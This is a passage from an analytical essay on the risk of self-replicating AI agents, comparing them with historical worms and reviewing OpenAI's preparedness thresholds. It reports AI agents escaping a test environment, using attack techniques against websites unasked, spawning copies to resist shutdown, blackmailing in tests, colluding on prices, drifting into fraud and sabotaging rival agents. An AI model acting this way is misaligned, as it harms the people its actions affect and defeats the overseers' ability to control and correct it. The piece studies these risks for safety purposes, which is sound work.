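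The ability to adapt makes an outbreak harder to eliminate, but at present it also makes the outbreak much slower to start, because an agent that reasons about each target is slower and needs more computing power than a worm that repeats a fixed attack. WannaCry reached hundreds of thousands of machines in days, while the AI worm reached about 20 in a week, even on an undefended test network. The AI worm also needs GPUs, or contact with copies that have them, and this creates traces that defenders can look for.

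So the history of worms is good evidence against a rapid takeover by agents that break into machines, at least while they remain this slow. It is weaker evidence that people could eliminate the agents, because past defences relied on worms being unable to change their methods. The experiments don't show whether people could eliminate them either, because Guan and colleagues measured spread without active removal. Estimating $\mu$ would require a similar test against a competent security team that was free to change its own methods.

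The comparison with worms is least useful for agents that earn enough to cover their expenses. WannaCry's victims saw a ransom demand on their screens and wanted the worm removed at once. The bicycle shop's customers receive their brake pads and the hosting companies are paid, so nobody is trying to remove the agents. If such agents began to multiply, the removal rate might stay close to zero until they did enough harm for somebody to look for them. If their number doubled every three days, and they had enough money and machines to sustain that growth, every 15 days of delay would leave 32 times as many to find.

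## How serious harm could come about without intent

The fifth premise is that a large population of agents will do catastrophic harm in its ordinary operation, without anyone intending it. The agents in the bicycle shop sell brake pads and pay their rent, and it isn't obvious how even a million agents like them would hurt anyone.

*Unintended harm* is damage that neither the agent nor its maker aims to cause, even if they foresee it. A delivery company knows that its vans make traffic worse, but it sends them out to deliver parcels. An agent might likewise predict that its copies will slow down a shared service and start them anyway, because its goal gives it no reason not to.

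### Four mechanisms

Agents that only try to keep running could do harm in at least four ways. They could use up resources that other people need, damage the machines and accounts they occupy, gradually turn to crime because it is profitable, or obstruct the people who try to stop them.

Overuse starts with something harmless. Suppose the bicycle shop's agent checks a supplier's prices every ten minutes, and every copy of it does the same. The supplier's website can answer 100 requests a second and already receives 90. If requests arrive at random, a standard formula for queues gives the average response time in seconds as

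$$T = \frac{1}{C - L},$$

where $C$ is the number of requests the website can answer per second and $L$ is the number that arrive. At 90 requests a second, visitors wait a tenth of a second on average. If 5,400 copies of the agent add nine requests a second, the wait rises to a full second, and with 6,000 copies the website can't keep up at all. Agents that try again whenever a page fails to load then add still more requests.

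OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports a similar failure inside OpenAI in July 2026, during the events that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. Sustained activity by agents destabilised an internal service and caused an outage. OpenAI had started these agents itself, so the outage is evidence that many busy agents can disrupt a shared service, but not evidence of replication.

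An agent can also damage the machine it runs on. To free disk space for its weights, it might delete what look like old backups but are the only copy of somebody's tax records. Or it might break a hosting company's rules, leading the company to close the account and its legitimate owner to lose everything stored there. Agents can similarly take over part of a website. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI agents ran their own message board on a German wiki. Nobody knows how common such incidents are. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that the transparency laws passed in the US so far would not cover such incidents.

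The drift into crime could be gradual. In a slow month, the shop's agent might delay refunds by a week to pay the rent. This works, so it makes a note to delay refunds whenever money is short. A later copy takes orders for parts that are out of stock, and a copy of that one takes orders for parts that don't exist. Qu and colleagues argue that an agent trying to maintain its income may discover that illegal work pays much better than legal work, even if its maker built it for something harmless. Unlike most criminal software, it could then refine its methods based on what worked.

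The threat of being caught may not prevent this. In the earlier example, an honest agent had a weekly surplus of $32 and needed $320 to set up a copy. Suppose a fraudulent agent takes in an extra $200 a week, but has a 10% chance each week that a platform catches it and shuts it down. It lasts ten weeks on average and earns enough in that time for about seven copies. Honest agents would multiply faster only if platforms caught more than 60% of the fraudulent ones every week.

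This claim rests on argument rather than observation. Qu and colleagues note that people already use language models for spam and phishing. In those cases, however, a person chose the crime. The nearest experimental evidence comes from the simulated contest for contracts, in which agents that rewrote their own instructions began to misrepresent their abilities. Qu and colleagues expect that training agents to respect laws and ethics would make the drift less likely, but they doubt that such training would prevent it entirely over long periods.

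Fraud is a borderline case of unintended harm. The agent deceives its victim on purpose, but the victim's loss is not its goal, and it would earn the money honestly if that paid as well. The harm could also extend offline. Agents can already hire people for physical tasks through a website called RentaHuman, and Qu and colleagues imagine an agent recruiting couriers to distribute drugs.

The same behaviour that keeps a shop running through an outage can also obstruct a shutdown. When an administrator shuts down one copy of an agent, a copy on another server may detect a failure and start a replacement. The administrator shuts that down too, and after a few rounds disconnects the whole building from the network, which may do more harm than the agent did. *SurvAIval* found that some current models act against the mechanisms that would remove them, but its scenarios were simulated and involved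 single agents. No experiment has measured the damage from a long contest between administrators and a population of agents.

### The Morris worm

Self-copying software has already done unintended harm on a large scale. On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the internet. His stated aim was to show how poor computer network security was, and he said he had not meant the worm to be destructive. A friend said Morris wrote it simply to see whether it could be done.

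The worm's code largely supports Morris's claim that he did not intend to cause damage. It did not delete or change files, and it contained no hidden instructions to do damage later. But Morris did intend to break into other people's computers. He also designed the worm to hide its activity, and he released it from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology so that nobody would trace it to Cornell. A court convicted him of computer fraud and abuse, and in 1991 an appeals court ruled that the prosecutors did not have to prove he had meant to cause the losses.

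Those losses came from the worm's rule for machines it had already infected. The worm checked each machine for an existing copy and normally did not install another if it found one. Morris worried that administrators would protect their machines by making them falsely report a copy, so he had the worm install another one time in seven regardless of the answer.

A simplified calculation shows why one in seven was too high. Once the worm has reached nearly every machine it can infect, almost every contact is with an infected machine, and one contact in seven produces an extra copy, which then makes contacts of its own. If each copy contacts $q$ machines a day, the number of copies doubles every $7 \ln 2 / q$ days. At one contact an hour, it doubles about every five hours, even though almost no new machines are left to infect.

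Morris had also designed the worm to stop when someone shut the computer down. If each machine was shut down once a week, a seventh of the copies would disappear each day, but copies would still accumulate if each made more than one contact a day. The real worm clogged machines within hours. A rate of one in seventy instead of one in seven would have slowed the growth, but copies that made more than ten contacts a day would still have accumulated until the machines failed or people intervened.

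The harm therefore came from a survival measure. Morris added the rule to get past a defence that administrators might use. In terms of the four mechanisms, this attempt to resist removal led to overuse, which disabled the machines the worm depended on.

Removing the worm was frustrating. *A Tour of the Worm*, by Donn Seeley of the University of Utah, reports that new processes appeared faster than administrators could kill them. When they restarted a computer, it was overloaded again within minutes. Regional networks disconnected from the national backbone for several days to prevent reinfection while they cleaned their machines. According to *Computer Security* (1989), a review by the GAO, the US Congress's auditing agency, experts at universities had removed the worm from most sites within two days. The worm took up computing and staff time but did no permanent damage.

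Most accounts say that the worm infected about 6,000 computers, though GAO wrote that it had "reportedly" infected up to that many. Paul Graham, a programmer who knew Morris, says he was there when people came up with the number. By his account, someone guessed that about 60,000 computers were connected to the internet and that the worm might have infected a tenth of them. Clifford Stoll, a systems administrator who helped fight the worm, found 2,000 infected computers within 15 hours and put the total at only "a couple thousand". The usual figure could therefore be about three times too high. The cost is even less certain, since Stoll's estimate ranged from $100,000 to $10 million.

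### A hundred dead machines at Xerox

*The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) reports an earlier accident with software that had permission to spread. Shoch and Hupp worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, California, which had more than 100 computers on one network. Many were idle at night, so the researchers wrote worms that spread a useful computation across several machines. If one machine dropped out, the worm found another idle one and copied the program there.

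One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running on a few machines as a test. The next morning they found dozens of machines dead. When someone restarted one, the worm soon took it over and it crashed again. Some of the computers that might still have been running the worm were in locked rooms, so nobody could switch them off by hand. Shoch and Hupp had built in an emergency signal to stop every part of the worm. It worked, but 100 machines around the building had crashed.

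They never established the cause, but they suspected that a copy had been corrupted on its way between machines, so that it could still spread but crashed as soon as it started. The worm therefore never had enough working parts and kept looking for new machines. If so, the fault stopped the program from doing its job but not from spreading. An agent could fail in a similar way if a bad edit to its notes left it unable to answer customers but still able to rent servers.

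Ordinary network faults could also make a healthy worm too large. If the connection between the two halves of a two-part worm failed, each half treated the other as lost and found a new partner. Once someone repaired the connection, there were two worms. The bicycle shop could likewise end up with four agents if its two hosting companies lost contact for an afternoon and each agent set up a replacement for the other.

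The damage at Xerox was mild partly because the researchers had left out the software a worm would have needed to write to a disk. The accident also led to better controls, including a separate program that could shrink or stop an oversized worm. After the initial test period, the worms ran without trouble until somebody stopped them, in one case for more than a month. Shoch and Hupp could control the worms this way because they had written the program and worked in the building where it ran, advantages that a hosting company lacks when it discovers a stranger's agent on its servers.

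### The Medicare data portal

Neither of these worms could learn or plan. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an agent that could, but that did not replicate, got into a public statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it was an internal OpenAI agent without the safeguards typical of public models, and its task was to research medical spending. After trying and failing to get non-public data from another government body, it turned to the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

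OpenAI wrote in an e-mail to the agency that runs Medicare that the agent had read parts of internal files and settings and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information, deleted anything, or kept its access.

It is disputed whether the agent hacked the portal. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reports that the website's archived code directed visitors to an entry point that required no login, so the agent may simply have followed those directions. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the journalist that it was unclear whether the incident was a hack "in the normal sense of the term". OpenAI's e-mail describes how the agent got the server to carry out its instructions, which suggests that the agent did more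 than visit an open page. The agency's security team also confirmed that the portal had a vulnerability.

Nobody had asked the agent to break into anything. The research group Transluce found that agents it linked to OpenAI had used real attack techniques against other websites in May and June, also while doing mundane data-retrieval tasks. These cases support one step of the argument, that an agent may treat a refusal as an obstacle even when its task is dull and legal. They are not evidence that such an agent would copy itself, and the direct damage in Australia was slight. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* concluded that the incident mattered less for its immediate effects than for what it revealed about the country's preparedness.

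The delay in reporting and responding to the incident was more worrying than the damage it caused. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of runs, but the company did not e-mail the agency until 10 September, 83 days after the event. The agency then took almost 36 hours to start dealing with the message. A population of self-replicating agents could have grown a great deal in that time.

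### What could turn a nuisance into a catastrophe

All of these incidents were nuisances. A catastrophe would require more, and four conditions seem to matter most: the number of agents, how much people depend on the systems the agents affect, lasting competition for computing power and energy, and damage that people can't undo.

#### Size

Self-copying software can reach very large numbers of machines. The Code Red worm had infected 359,000 computers by 19 July 2001, less than a week after its release. Whether learning agents could do the same is conjecture, since the AI worm in the week-long laboratory test reached only about 20 machines. Infecting many machines is also not enough to cause a catastrophe, since society carried on much as before after Code Red.

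A large number of copies is more dangerous if they all make the same mistake at once. Suppose there are 100,000 copies, and each has a one in a thousand chance per day of disabling the machine it runs on. If the copies fail independently, about 100 machines go down each day, and repair teams can plan for that. If the copies always fail together, all 100,000 machines go down on the same day about once every three years. The average damage is the same, but only the second pattern could overwhelm the repair teams.

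Copies in one lineage share their weights and much of their harness and notes, so they would probably share many mistakes. The accident at Xerox may be a small example, if one corrupted copy caused all the crashes. No one knows how closely the mistakes of real agents would match after months of separate experience. Adam and Eve, the two Spore.fun agents with identical code, diverged within about two weeks, which suggests that some shared faults would disappear over time.

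#### Dependence

In 1988, the Morris worm disrupted most of the major research centres in the United States, but the main harm was a few days' lost work for researchers. Few hospitals or banks depended on the internet then. In 2017, WannaCry disrupted Britain's National Health Service, which showed that self-copying software can interfere with medical care. WannaCry was written to do damage, but a cancelled operation is just as bad for the patient when the cause is an accident.

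An agent could disrupt a hospital without entering its computers, by overloading a hosting company that the hospital uses or a payment service that its suppliers use. The outage at OpenAI is evidence that such an overload can happen, because many agents relied on one service and made it fail. The later steps, from the overload to serious harm, are mostly conjecture. Hospitals have backup generators and paper forms, banks keep separate systems, and power stations don't normally run on rented web servers. These arrangements cope better with a few hours of disruption than with a month of it, so the harm would depend heavily on how long the disruption lasts.

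People could also come to depend on the agents themselves. If thousands of small businesses let self-supporting agents handle their orders and payments, shutting the agents down would hurt those businesses at once, while leaving the agents running might do no visible harm for years. A government weighing that certain loss against an uncertain one would be tempted to delay a shutdown.

#### Competition for computing power and energy

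For a couple of days, the Morris worm took up computing time that researchers needed. A population of agents that pays for its own servers could do the same for years, and no one else could use that capacity while the agents were running on it.

Only a very large population would cause a serious electricity shortage, however. Suppose each copy keeps one data-centre chip busy and draws about a kilowatt, including cooling. A million copies would use a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. That could strain the grid in one region, but it wouldn't leave a large country short of electricity. A hundred million copies might, but the limited supply of chips would probably keep the population from growing that large.

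Agents that pay for computing give companies a reason to build more of it, whereas agents that steal it do not. A population of agents could deprive people of energy only if it kept outbidding them even as prices rose, or gained some control over how chips and power stations are built. No experiment comes close to showing that agents can do either.

Agents could compete for paid work as well as computing power. Qu and colleagues expect that agents which copy themselves cheaply would push down pay for standardised online work, and that freelance programmers at entry and middle levels would suffer most. This is more plausible than an energy shortage and would need far fewer agents, but the harm would fall far short of a catastrophe.

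#### Irreversibility

Harm can be irreversible because people can't remove the agents or because they can't repair what the agents did, and either problem can occur without the other. Some computer viruses may circulate for decades without doing much damage, while an agent that wipes a hospital's only copy of its records does permanent damage even if someone deletes the agent a minute later.

The precedents are fairly reassuring on both points. Most sites were free of the Morris worm in two days, and the Xerox machines needed only a restart. But people stopped the Morris worm partly by disconnecting networks for several days, which caused little disruption because so little depended on them. More depends on networks today, so an outbreak would do more harm, and disconnecting them to stop it would be more disruptive.

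A learning population might survive every attempt to remove it, but this remains conjecture. Even if it did survive, it might be like the common cold, which nobody has eradicated and most people tolerate. It would be dangerous if it were large and disrupted essential services for longer than their backups last. No recorded incident has come close to this.

### A costly pest or something worse?

A sceptic can accept all four mechanisms and still expect the result to be only a costly nuisance. Spam, viruses and worms have circulated for decades, and people have responded by buying security software and hiring administrators. A population of agents that does more harm would also tend to face a higher removal rate. If copies of the shop's agent brought down a payment service, for example, banks, hosting companies and the police would all start looking for them that day.

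Boudry's remark that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts applies here too, because the agents need people to maintain their servers and customers with money to buy what they sell. Sceptics therefore have a reason to expect limited damage even if no one defends against the agents.

An agent may overuse a resource even if it depends on it. The Morris worm needed working computers and crashed them anyway, and so did the worm at Xerox. Neither worm could learn, but even an agent that can learn may have little reason to hold back when it shares a resource with many others. If one of 10,000 copies starts an extra process, it gets all the benefit and suffers only a small part of the slowdown. Fishing crews have emptied fisheries for the same reason. The copies could avoid this by coordinating, but that might also make them harder for people to stop.

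Qu and colleagues also reply to the sceptic's claim that self-supporting agents will be too rare to matter. They point out that early malware, networks of hijacked computers and blockchains all looked marginal at first but had lasting effects. None of the three caused a catastrophe, however, so these examples support the sceptic's case about as much as they weaken it.

Earlier self-replicating programs could not change much by themselves. GAO found that a few changes to the Morris worm could have caused widespread damage. In 1988 a programmer would have had to make those changes, but a learning agent might make them itself. The worm could also infect only two families of computer, a limit that would not apply to an agent that can work out how to install itself on unfamiliar hardware. A population of agents that is only a nuisance at first could therefore spread to very different systems within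 a few years.

But this reply does not show that the changes would be for the worse. Selection would favour whatever keeps copies running, and people are more likely to shut down an agent that causes visible damage. The survivors would probably be less noticeable than their ancestors, and perhaps more useful. They might still do harm that is thinly spread or hard to trace, such as small frauds and slightly slower services, because nobody would have much reason to track them down.

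The sceptic is therefore probably right that the agents would be only a pest in the early years. But because they caused so little trouble, their population could grow large and become part of systems that people rely on. The agents could then fail all at once, as in the example of the 100,000 copies that share a mistake. People would have little warning, since each year without a disaster would look like more evidence for the sceptic's view.

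## How this differs from machines built to attack

A *hostile machine* is one whose designer wants it to do damage. Examples are malware written to destroy hospital records and an autonomous weapon that finds and shoots people. An ordinary AI agent becomes a hostile machine when somebody tells it to harm people, and that person then counts as its designer. The definition depends on the designer's purpose, so a machine built to attack is hostile even if it fails completely, and great damage doesn't make a machine hostile if nobody meant it to be dangerous.

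A victim may not be able to tell at first whether an agent was meant to cause harm. In an earlier example, 6,000 copies of the bicycle shop's agent overloaded a supplier's website by checking prices too often. A former employee with a grudge could tell an agent to overload the same website, and the supplier's customers would see the same error messages. If the supplier began to publish a daily price list, the shop's agents could download it once and stop checking the website, because they needed only the prices. The former employee's agent would continue, because it had been told to cause the outage.

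### Six differences

| | Hostile machine | Survival-seeking replicator |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Damage that its designer wants | Staying in operation, often to do some ordinary task |
| Targets | Victims the designer picked, or anyone within reach | Any machine, account or customer that helps it keep running |
| When it stops | When it has done the damage or its designer calls it off | When it runs out of resources, people remove every copy, or it no longer has a reason to continue |
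| Deterrence and bargaining | People can threaten or pay the designer | There may be nobody to threaten, and a deal would have to bind every copy |
| Responsibility | The designer and whoever released it | Perhaps the owner, the developer or the hosting company, none of whom wanted the harm |
| Warning signs | Threats, political conflict and smaller trial attacks | Rising scores on replication tests, accounts that nobody recognises and unexplained computing bills |

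An agent that needs servers might agree to stop copying itself in return for free ones, but any agents that break the deal could soon outnumber those that keep it. Suppose hosting companies make this offer to 1,000 copies, and 990 keep to it. If the other ten double in number every three days, they will outnumber the 990 in about 20 days. Members of a criminal gang may also break a deal, but their numbers don't grow this fast.

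The unintended case has different warning signs because nobody plans it. Intelligence services can look for people preparing an attack, but here there may be none to find. Tests like those of Black and colleagues can reveal that agents are becoming able to replicate, and banks and hosting companies are the most likely to notice that some have started replicating.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

Two hostile machines from 2017 show how far a designer's wishes and the actual damage can diverge.

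WannaCry, which locked people's files and demanded a ransom, appeared on 12 May 2017. It affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. In England, it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other health services. Only 34 of these trusts were locked out of their devices. The other 46 were disrupted for other reasons, such as shutting down their e-mail as a precaution and going back to pen and paper. NHS England estimated that the attack led to more than 19,000 cancelled appointments.

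NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, had warned trusts in March and April to patch their systems. It had also inspected 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. The warnings concerned a weakness that any self-copying program might use, so they would have been just as useful against one that wasn't designed to cause harm.

WannaCry's makers gained very little. Threatpost's *Someone Failed to Contain WannaCry* puts the ransom payments at $140,000, or less than 70 cents per computer, and no NHS organisation paid. The malware expert Jake Williams told Threatpost he was "100 percent sure" that nobody had meant to release this version of the worm, and that it had probably escaped from a test environment before it was ready. It had no good way of matching payments to victims, and its built-in off switch was so poorly protected that an outside researcher activated it on the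 first day.

Williams is more certain than the evidence supports, because The Cipher Brief points out that a less skilled team could have made the same mistakes. If he is right, WannaCry was built to attack but spread before anyone had decided to use it. Either way, the makers earned nothing from the cancelled appointments, and the National Audit Office found that the NHS was not the specific target.

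NotPetya followed on 27 June. It also displayed a ransom demand, but no key could restore the files, so its purpose was destruction. Britain and the United States blamed Russia. The White House described the attack as part of an effort to destabilise Ukraine, but also as "reckless and indiscriminate" (Fortune, 2018).

NotPetya first hit customers of a popular Ukrainian accounting program, but it spread to organisations in 65 countries, including Rosneft, Russia's state-owned oil company. In *The Subversive Trilemma*, a study of Russian cyber operations against Ukraine, Maschmeyer argues that the hackers lost control, citing a technical analysis that found they had underestimated how far the program could spread. In his view, attackers generally have to trade off speed, intensity and control, and NotPetya's makers gave up control. The White House called the attack "reckless", which fits a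 slightly different account, in which the makers knew that NotPetya might spread abroad and didn't care. In both accounts, the attackers did not plan the damage to Rosneft.

A machine built to attack can also do harm its designer didn't intend, and once it spreads by itself, the designer may have little more control over it than anyone else. But a designer can learn from the result. BadRabbit, the next program by the hackers who made NotPetya, reached only about 200 targets in October 2017. They had made its encryption reversible and had it spread only when people installed it. Maschmeyer estimates that it took twelve months to develop, compared with six for NotPetya. The United States didn't impose sanctions until March 2018, so punishment can't explain the extra care. If survival-seeking agents spread too far, there might be nobody left to write a more careful successor.

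Deterrence has worked less well than one might hope even where there is a designer. A state might hold back for fear of harming its own companies, but Tom Johansmeyer, writing for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, estimates that NotPetya cost Russia only about $245 million of the $10 billion lost worldwide. He argues that this is too little to change Russia's calculations. His estimate is rough. He doubled the number of known Russian victims, and for the two largest he guessed their losses as a share of those at comparable Western firms. But even a loss three times as large would be less than 0.05% of Russia's annual output.

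Prosecutors eventually charged people over deliberate attacks. The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* announced a complaint against Park Jin Hyok that covered WannaCry. In 2020, the department's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* announced charges against six members of Russia's military intelligence service and put the losses of three victims alone at nearly $1 billion. The Washington Times (2020) wrote that the six would probably never appear in an American court. If a self-replicating AI agent caused harm that no one intended, prosecutors might not know whom to charge.

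### A worm without its attacker

A worm that keeps spreading after the police arrest its author is still a hostile machine, because its author designed it to do damage. But in practice it has much in common with the survival-seeking replicator, since nobody can call it off.

PlugX, a malicious program that copies itself through USB drives, remained on computers after its operators abandoned it. SC Media reports infections at almost 2.5 million internet addresses in the six months from September 2023. The number of infected computers may differ, because one computer can use several addresses and several computers can share one. The security company Sekoia found that it could send infected machines a command to remove the worm, but it had no legal authority over other people's computers. The Record reports that Sekoia conceded the worm "cannot be completely stopped". According to the U.S. Department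 of Justice, the FBI obtained nine warrants and deleted PlugX from about 4,258 American computers by January 2025.

WannaCry is also still around, nine years after its outbreak. Kaspersky's *IT threat evolution in Q2 2026. Non-mobile statistics* reports that it attacked about 5,100 of the company's customers that quarter, or 7.14% of those attacked by ransomware. The figure doesn't distinguish old copies that never stopped spreading from copies that somebody released again.

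A learning worm might also change once its author no longer controlled it. A worm that destroys data on the machines it runs on, as NotPetya did, makes it harder for itself to keep running, so selection would tend to favour less destructive copies. After enough generations, a worm built to attack could become a replicator that acts to survive. This is an inference, since nobody has observed it and PlugX can't learn.

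### Extortion that nobody ordered

The bicycle shop's agent might discover from old invoices that a supplier has been evading import duties, and demand a discount in return for keeping quiet. This is extortion, but the agent isn't a hostile machine, because its owner only wanted the shop to run smoothly. If he later reads his messages, notices the discount and tells the agent to carry on, the agent becomes a hostile machine, even though its code hasn't changed.

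Models have shown the necessary behaviour in tests. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) describes a test that gave Claude Opus 4 access to fictional e-mails about its creators. Tangermann's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that Claude agents fixed prices with their competitors.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) also reports price-fixing. The researchers had three to eight agents sell the same goods, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents could exchange private messages, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

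Nobody told these agents to collude, but an owner who tells an agent to make as much money as possible, and sets no limits, should foresee that it might break the rules. Such an owner is reckless but not hostile, much as the White House thought NotPetya's makers were reckless about everyone outside Ukraine.

Extortion also makes bargaining more dangerous. A victim can pay the agent to go away, as people pay human blackmailers, but the agent can spend the money on copies of itself. In the earlier example, setting up a copy cost $320, so a payment of $3,200 would pay for ten more.

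### An attacker that copies itself to finish the job

An agent ordered to do harm may copy itself only because one copy isn't enough. For example, someone who wants a rival's website offline all Saturday might use an agent designed to start 1,000 copies of itself and shut them all down at midnight. This agent is a hostile machine that tries to survive only to carry out the attack, and only until the attack ends.

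With a thousand copies, however, the stopping rule has to be very reliable. If each copy independently has a one in a thousand chance of missing the order to stop, there is about a 63% chance that at least one keeps going. That copy matters little if it can't replicate, but it could start a new population if it still has the ability and the instruction to replace lost copies.

Still, whether an agent has an end date can matter more than whether its task is moral. A malicious agent that expires on Saturday is less likely to start a lasting population than the friendly agents in the bicycle shop.

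### Agents that fought over a shared machine

Agents can also attack one another when no person wants them to. Anthropic's August study tested this by giving three copies of the same Claude model conflicting jobs. Each had to rewrite the same program on the same machine in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first.

All the models Anthropic tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work with what Anthropic calls "increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware", disabled each other's accounts and repeatedly shut down each other's programs. Anthropic does not describe how the malware replicated, and does not report that the agents copied themselves. The study is therefore evidence about conflict between agents, and adds little to the evidence on the first premise.

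The models differed greatly in how the conflict ended. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour trials with each. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. In most trials with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict either ended when one agent locked the others out or did not end. The 98% includes some trials in which a Mythos 5 agent first locked the others out and only later restored their access. In many of the trials that ended well, the agents removed their malicious code, apologised and asked for a human to intervene.

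Each of these agents had an ordinary programming job, so none fits the definition of a hostile machine. Anthropic set up the conflict deliberately, but it says behaviour it had seen in real use inspired the experiment. Live Science mentions a related case that nobody arranged. Researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba reported in December 2025 that an experimental agent had broken out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission.

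Outside a laboratory, two lineages could fight over a server that both need. They might find it harder to make peace than Anthropic's agents did, since they would have no supervisor to appeal to and might run on different models. Lineages that made truces could also lose their machines to lineages that didn't. But agents that destroy their rivals' copies raise the removal rate, which would help people contain the population as a whole, though the machines they fight over may belong to somebody.

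### The rebellious robot

In the film *Terminator 2* (1991), a military computer network becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war when its operators try to switch it off. The argument in five premises does not depend on self-awareness. HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), is a closer match. It kills astronauts who are planning to disconnect it, and it does so to protect its mission, which is roughly the instrumental argument for self-preservation.

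People facing a population of self-replicating agents would have to find every copy, and most of the copies might be doing routine work for satisfied customers. HAL, in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is a single machine on a single ship, and the last astronaut ends the danger by removing its memory. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at HIM Business School, gave Live Science a better comparison than HAL when he called the replicating agent in the Palisade study "a worm with a planner attached".

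### Are criminals the nearer danger?

Some security experts think concern about runaway agents distracts from a more pressing problem. Jeff Watkins, the chief AI officer of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, told Live Science that the realistic near-term danger is criminals who use AI agents to speed up attacks they already know how to carry out. He thinks self-replication is probably less urgent than ransomware and stolen passwords. One reason is that an intruder who moves hundreds of gigabytes of model weights through a company's network is likely to attract attention.

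The comparison also favours Watkins because crime depends on few of the five premises. A thief can profit from one agent that works for one afternoon. The agent doesn't have to copy itself, protect itself or outpace anyone trying to remove it, and it needs no motive of its own because the thief has one. Watkins's order of priorities seems reasonable for somebody deciding what to protect a company against this year.

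But the unintended case could also begin with a criminal release. Somebody who wants to steal computing power has good reason to build a worm that keeps itself running, replaces lost copies and pays its own costs. Zhou and Freeman point out that an AI worm could carry its weights as part of the malware, which would leave no central point to shut off. If the worm's author goes to prison or loses interest, the copies can keep running even if nobody wants the damage. The author's instructions would have satisfied the second premise, and the release would have satisfied the third.

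Most criminals would probably prefer a tool they can switch off, because a ransomware gang has to be able to collect the money and unlock the files, and a worm that spreads out of control attracts the police. But WannaCry's makers may have lost control of their worm before they had finished it, and it would take only one such failure to create a lasting population of self-replicating agents.

Work against criminals would therefore also reduce the unintended danger, and patching software and closing accounts quickly help against both deliberate and unintended threats. But work against criminals would do little about the agents in the bicycle shop, because the owner committed no crime when he told them to keep the shop running.

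## Keeping reproduction under human control

The bicycle seller broke no law, but he never decided that his shop should have two agents. His agent made that decision by itself during an outage. People have *control over reproduction* when some person or institution decides whether an agent may make each copy, and can end any copy that exists. The seller could end both agents today by closing their hosting accounts, but nobody asked him before the second one started.

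Both sides of the dispute about AI evolution think human control over reproduction largely determines how dangerous AI can become. Boudry, who considers today's AI domesticated, writes in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that everything depends "on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction". Without such control, selection favours whatever is hardest to remove, and he notes that centuries of effort have eradicated only one human infectious disease, smallpox. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also use control over reproduction to distinguish breeder scenarios from ecosystem scenarios.

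A company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can refuse to start a copy and can stop any copy that is running. If it publishes the weights, it loses this control, because anyone can run the file and nobody can recall it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, releasing weights can require a new safety assessment, which is the developer's last chance to control later copies.

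When agents run on rented computing power, the remaining control over them is split among several companies. A hosting company can shut down a copy, but it usually doesn't know it is hosting one. In the shop example, the seller, two hosting companies and a bank could each stop part of the operation. None of them approved the second agent, and if the two agents made a hundred more, none would have a full list of the agents.

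### How OpenAI changed its threshold

The leading AI companies publish frameworks that commit them to extra precautions once a model reaches certain levels of ability. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a model that could rent a server or complete a small freelance job might count as "medium" for autonomy. A model that could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild given minimal human instruction" counted as "critical", the top level, even without evidence that its copies would do harm. OpenAI reasoned that people would find such a model very difficult to control, and that it might adapt to their attempts to shut it down. The company committed to stop developing any model that was still at the critical level after safeguards.

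In April 2025, OpenAI divided autonomy into three parts. One part, self-improvement, became a *tracked category*, for which OpenAI sets ability levels that trigger required precautions. Another, autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), became a *research category*, which OpenAI promises only to study. To qualify for tracking, a risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it left ARA out because the threat models were "not yet sufficiently mature", and that ARA might qualify later.

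The 2025 definition is also much narrower. A model counts only if it can survive, replicate, resist shutdown, gain resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The model must also do this without abilities that OpenAI tracks in other categories, such as hacking, so agents that spread by breaking into machines, like those in the Palisade tests, come under cybersecurity. The bicycle shop's agents rent their servers and commit no crime, so they come under neither category, no matter how many copies they make.

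The change is defensible because a company can't enforce a threshold that it doesn't know how to measure, and in early 2025 AISI and the Fudan team disagreed about what an agent had to do to count as self-replicating. But OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes tracked categories as areas with "mature evaluations", so a serious risk can stay off the list just because nobody has built good tests for it. OpenAI plans to respond to ARA by making it a tracked category, but the framework gives no test score at which that would happen.

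*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objects that a policy to "only defend against moves I can lay out in detail" is doomed. This is a good objection in the case of self-replication, although it is too sweeping as a general rule because companies can't prepare for every vaguely imagined danger. METR had published a fairly detailed threat model of self-replication the year before, and a population of agents that copies itself faster than people can remove it would clearly cause harm that can't be remedied. If OpenAI waited for a real case before considering the threat model mature, it would have waited too long.

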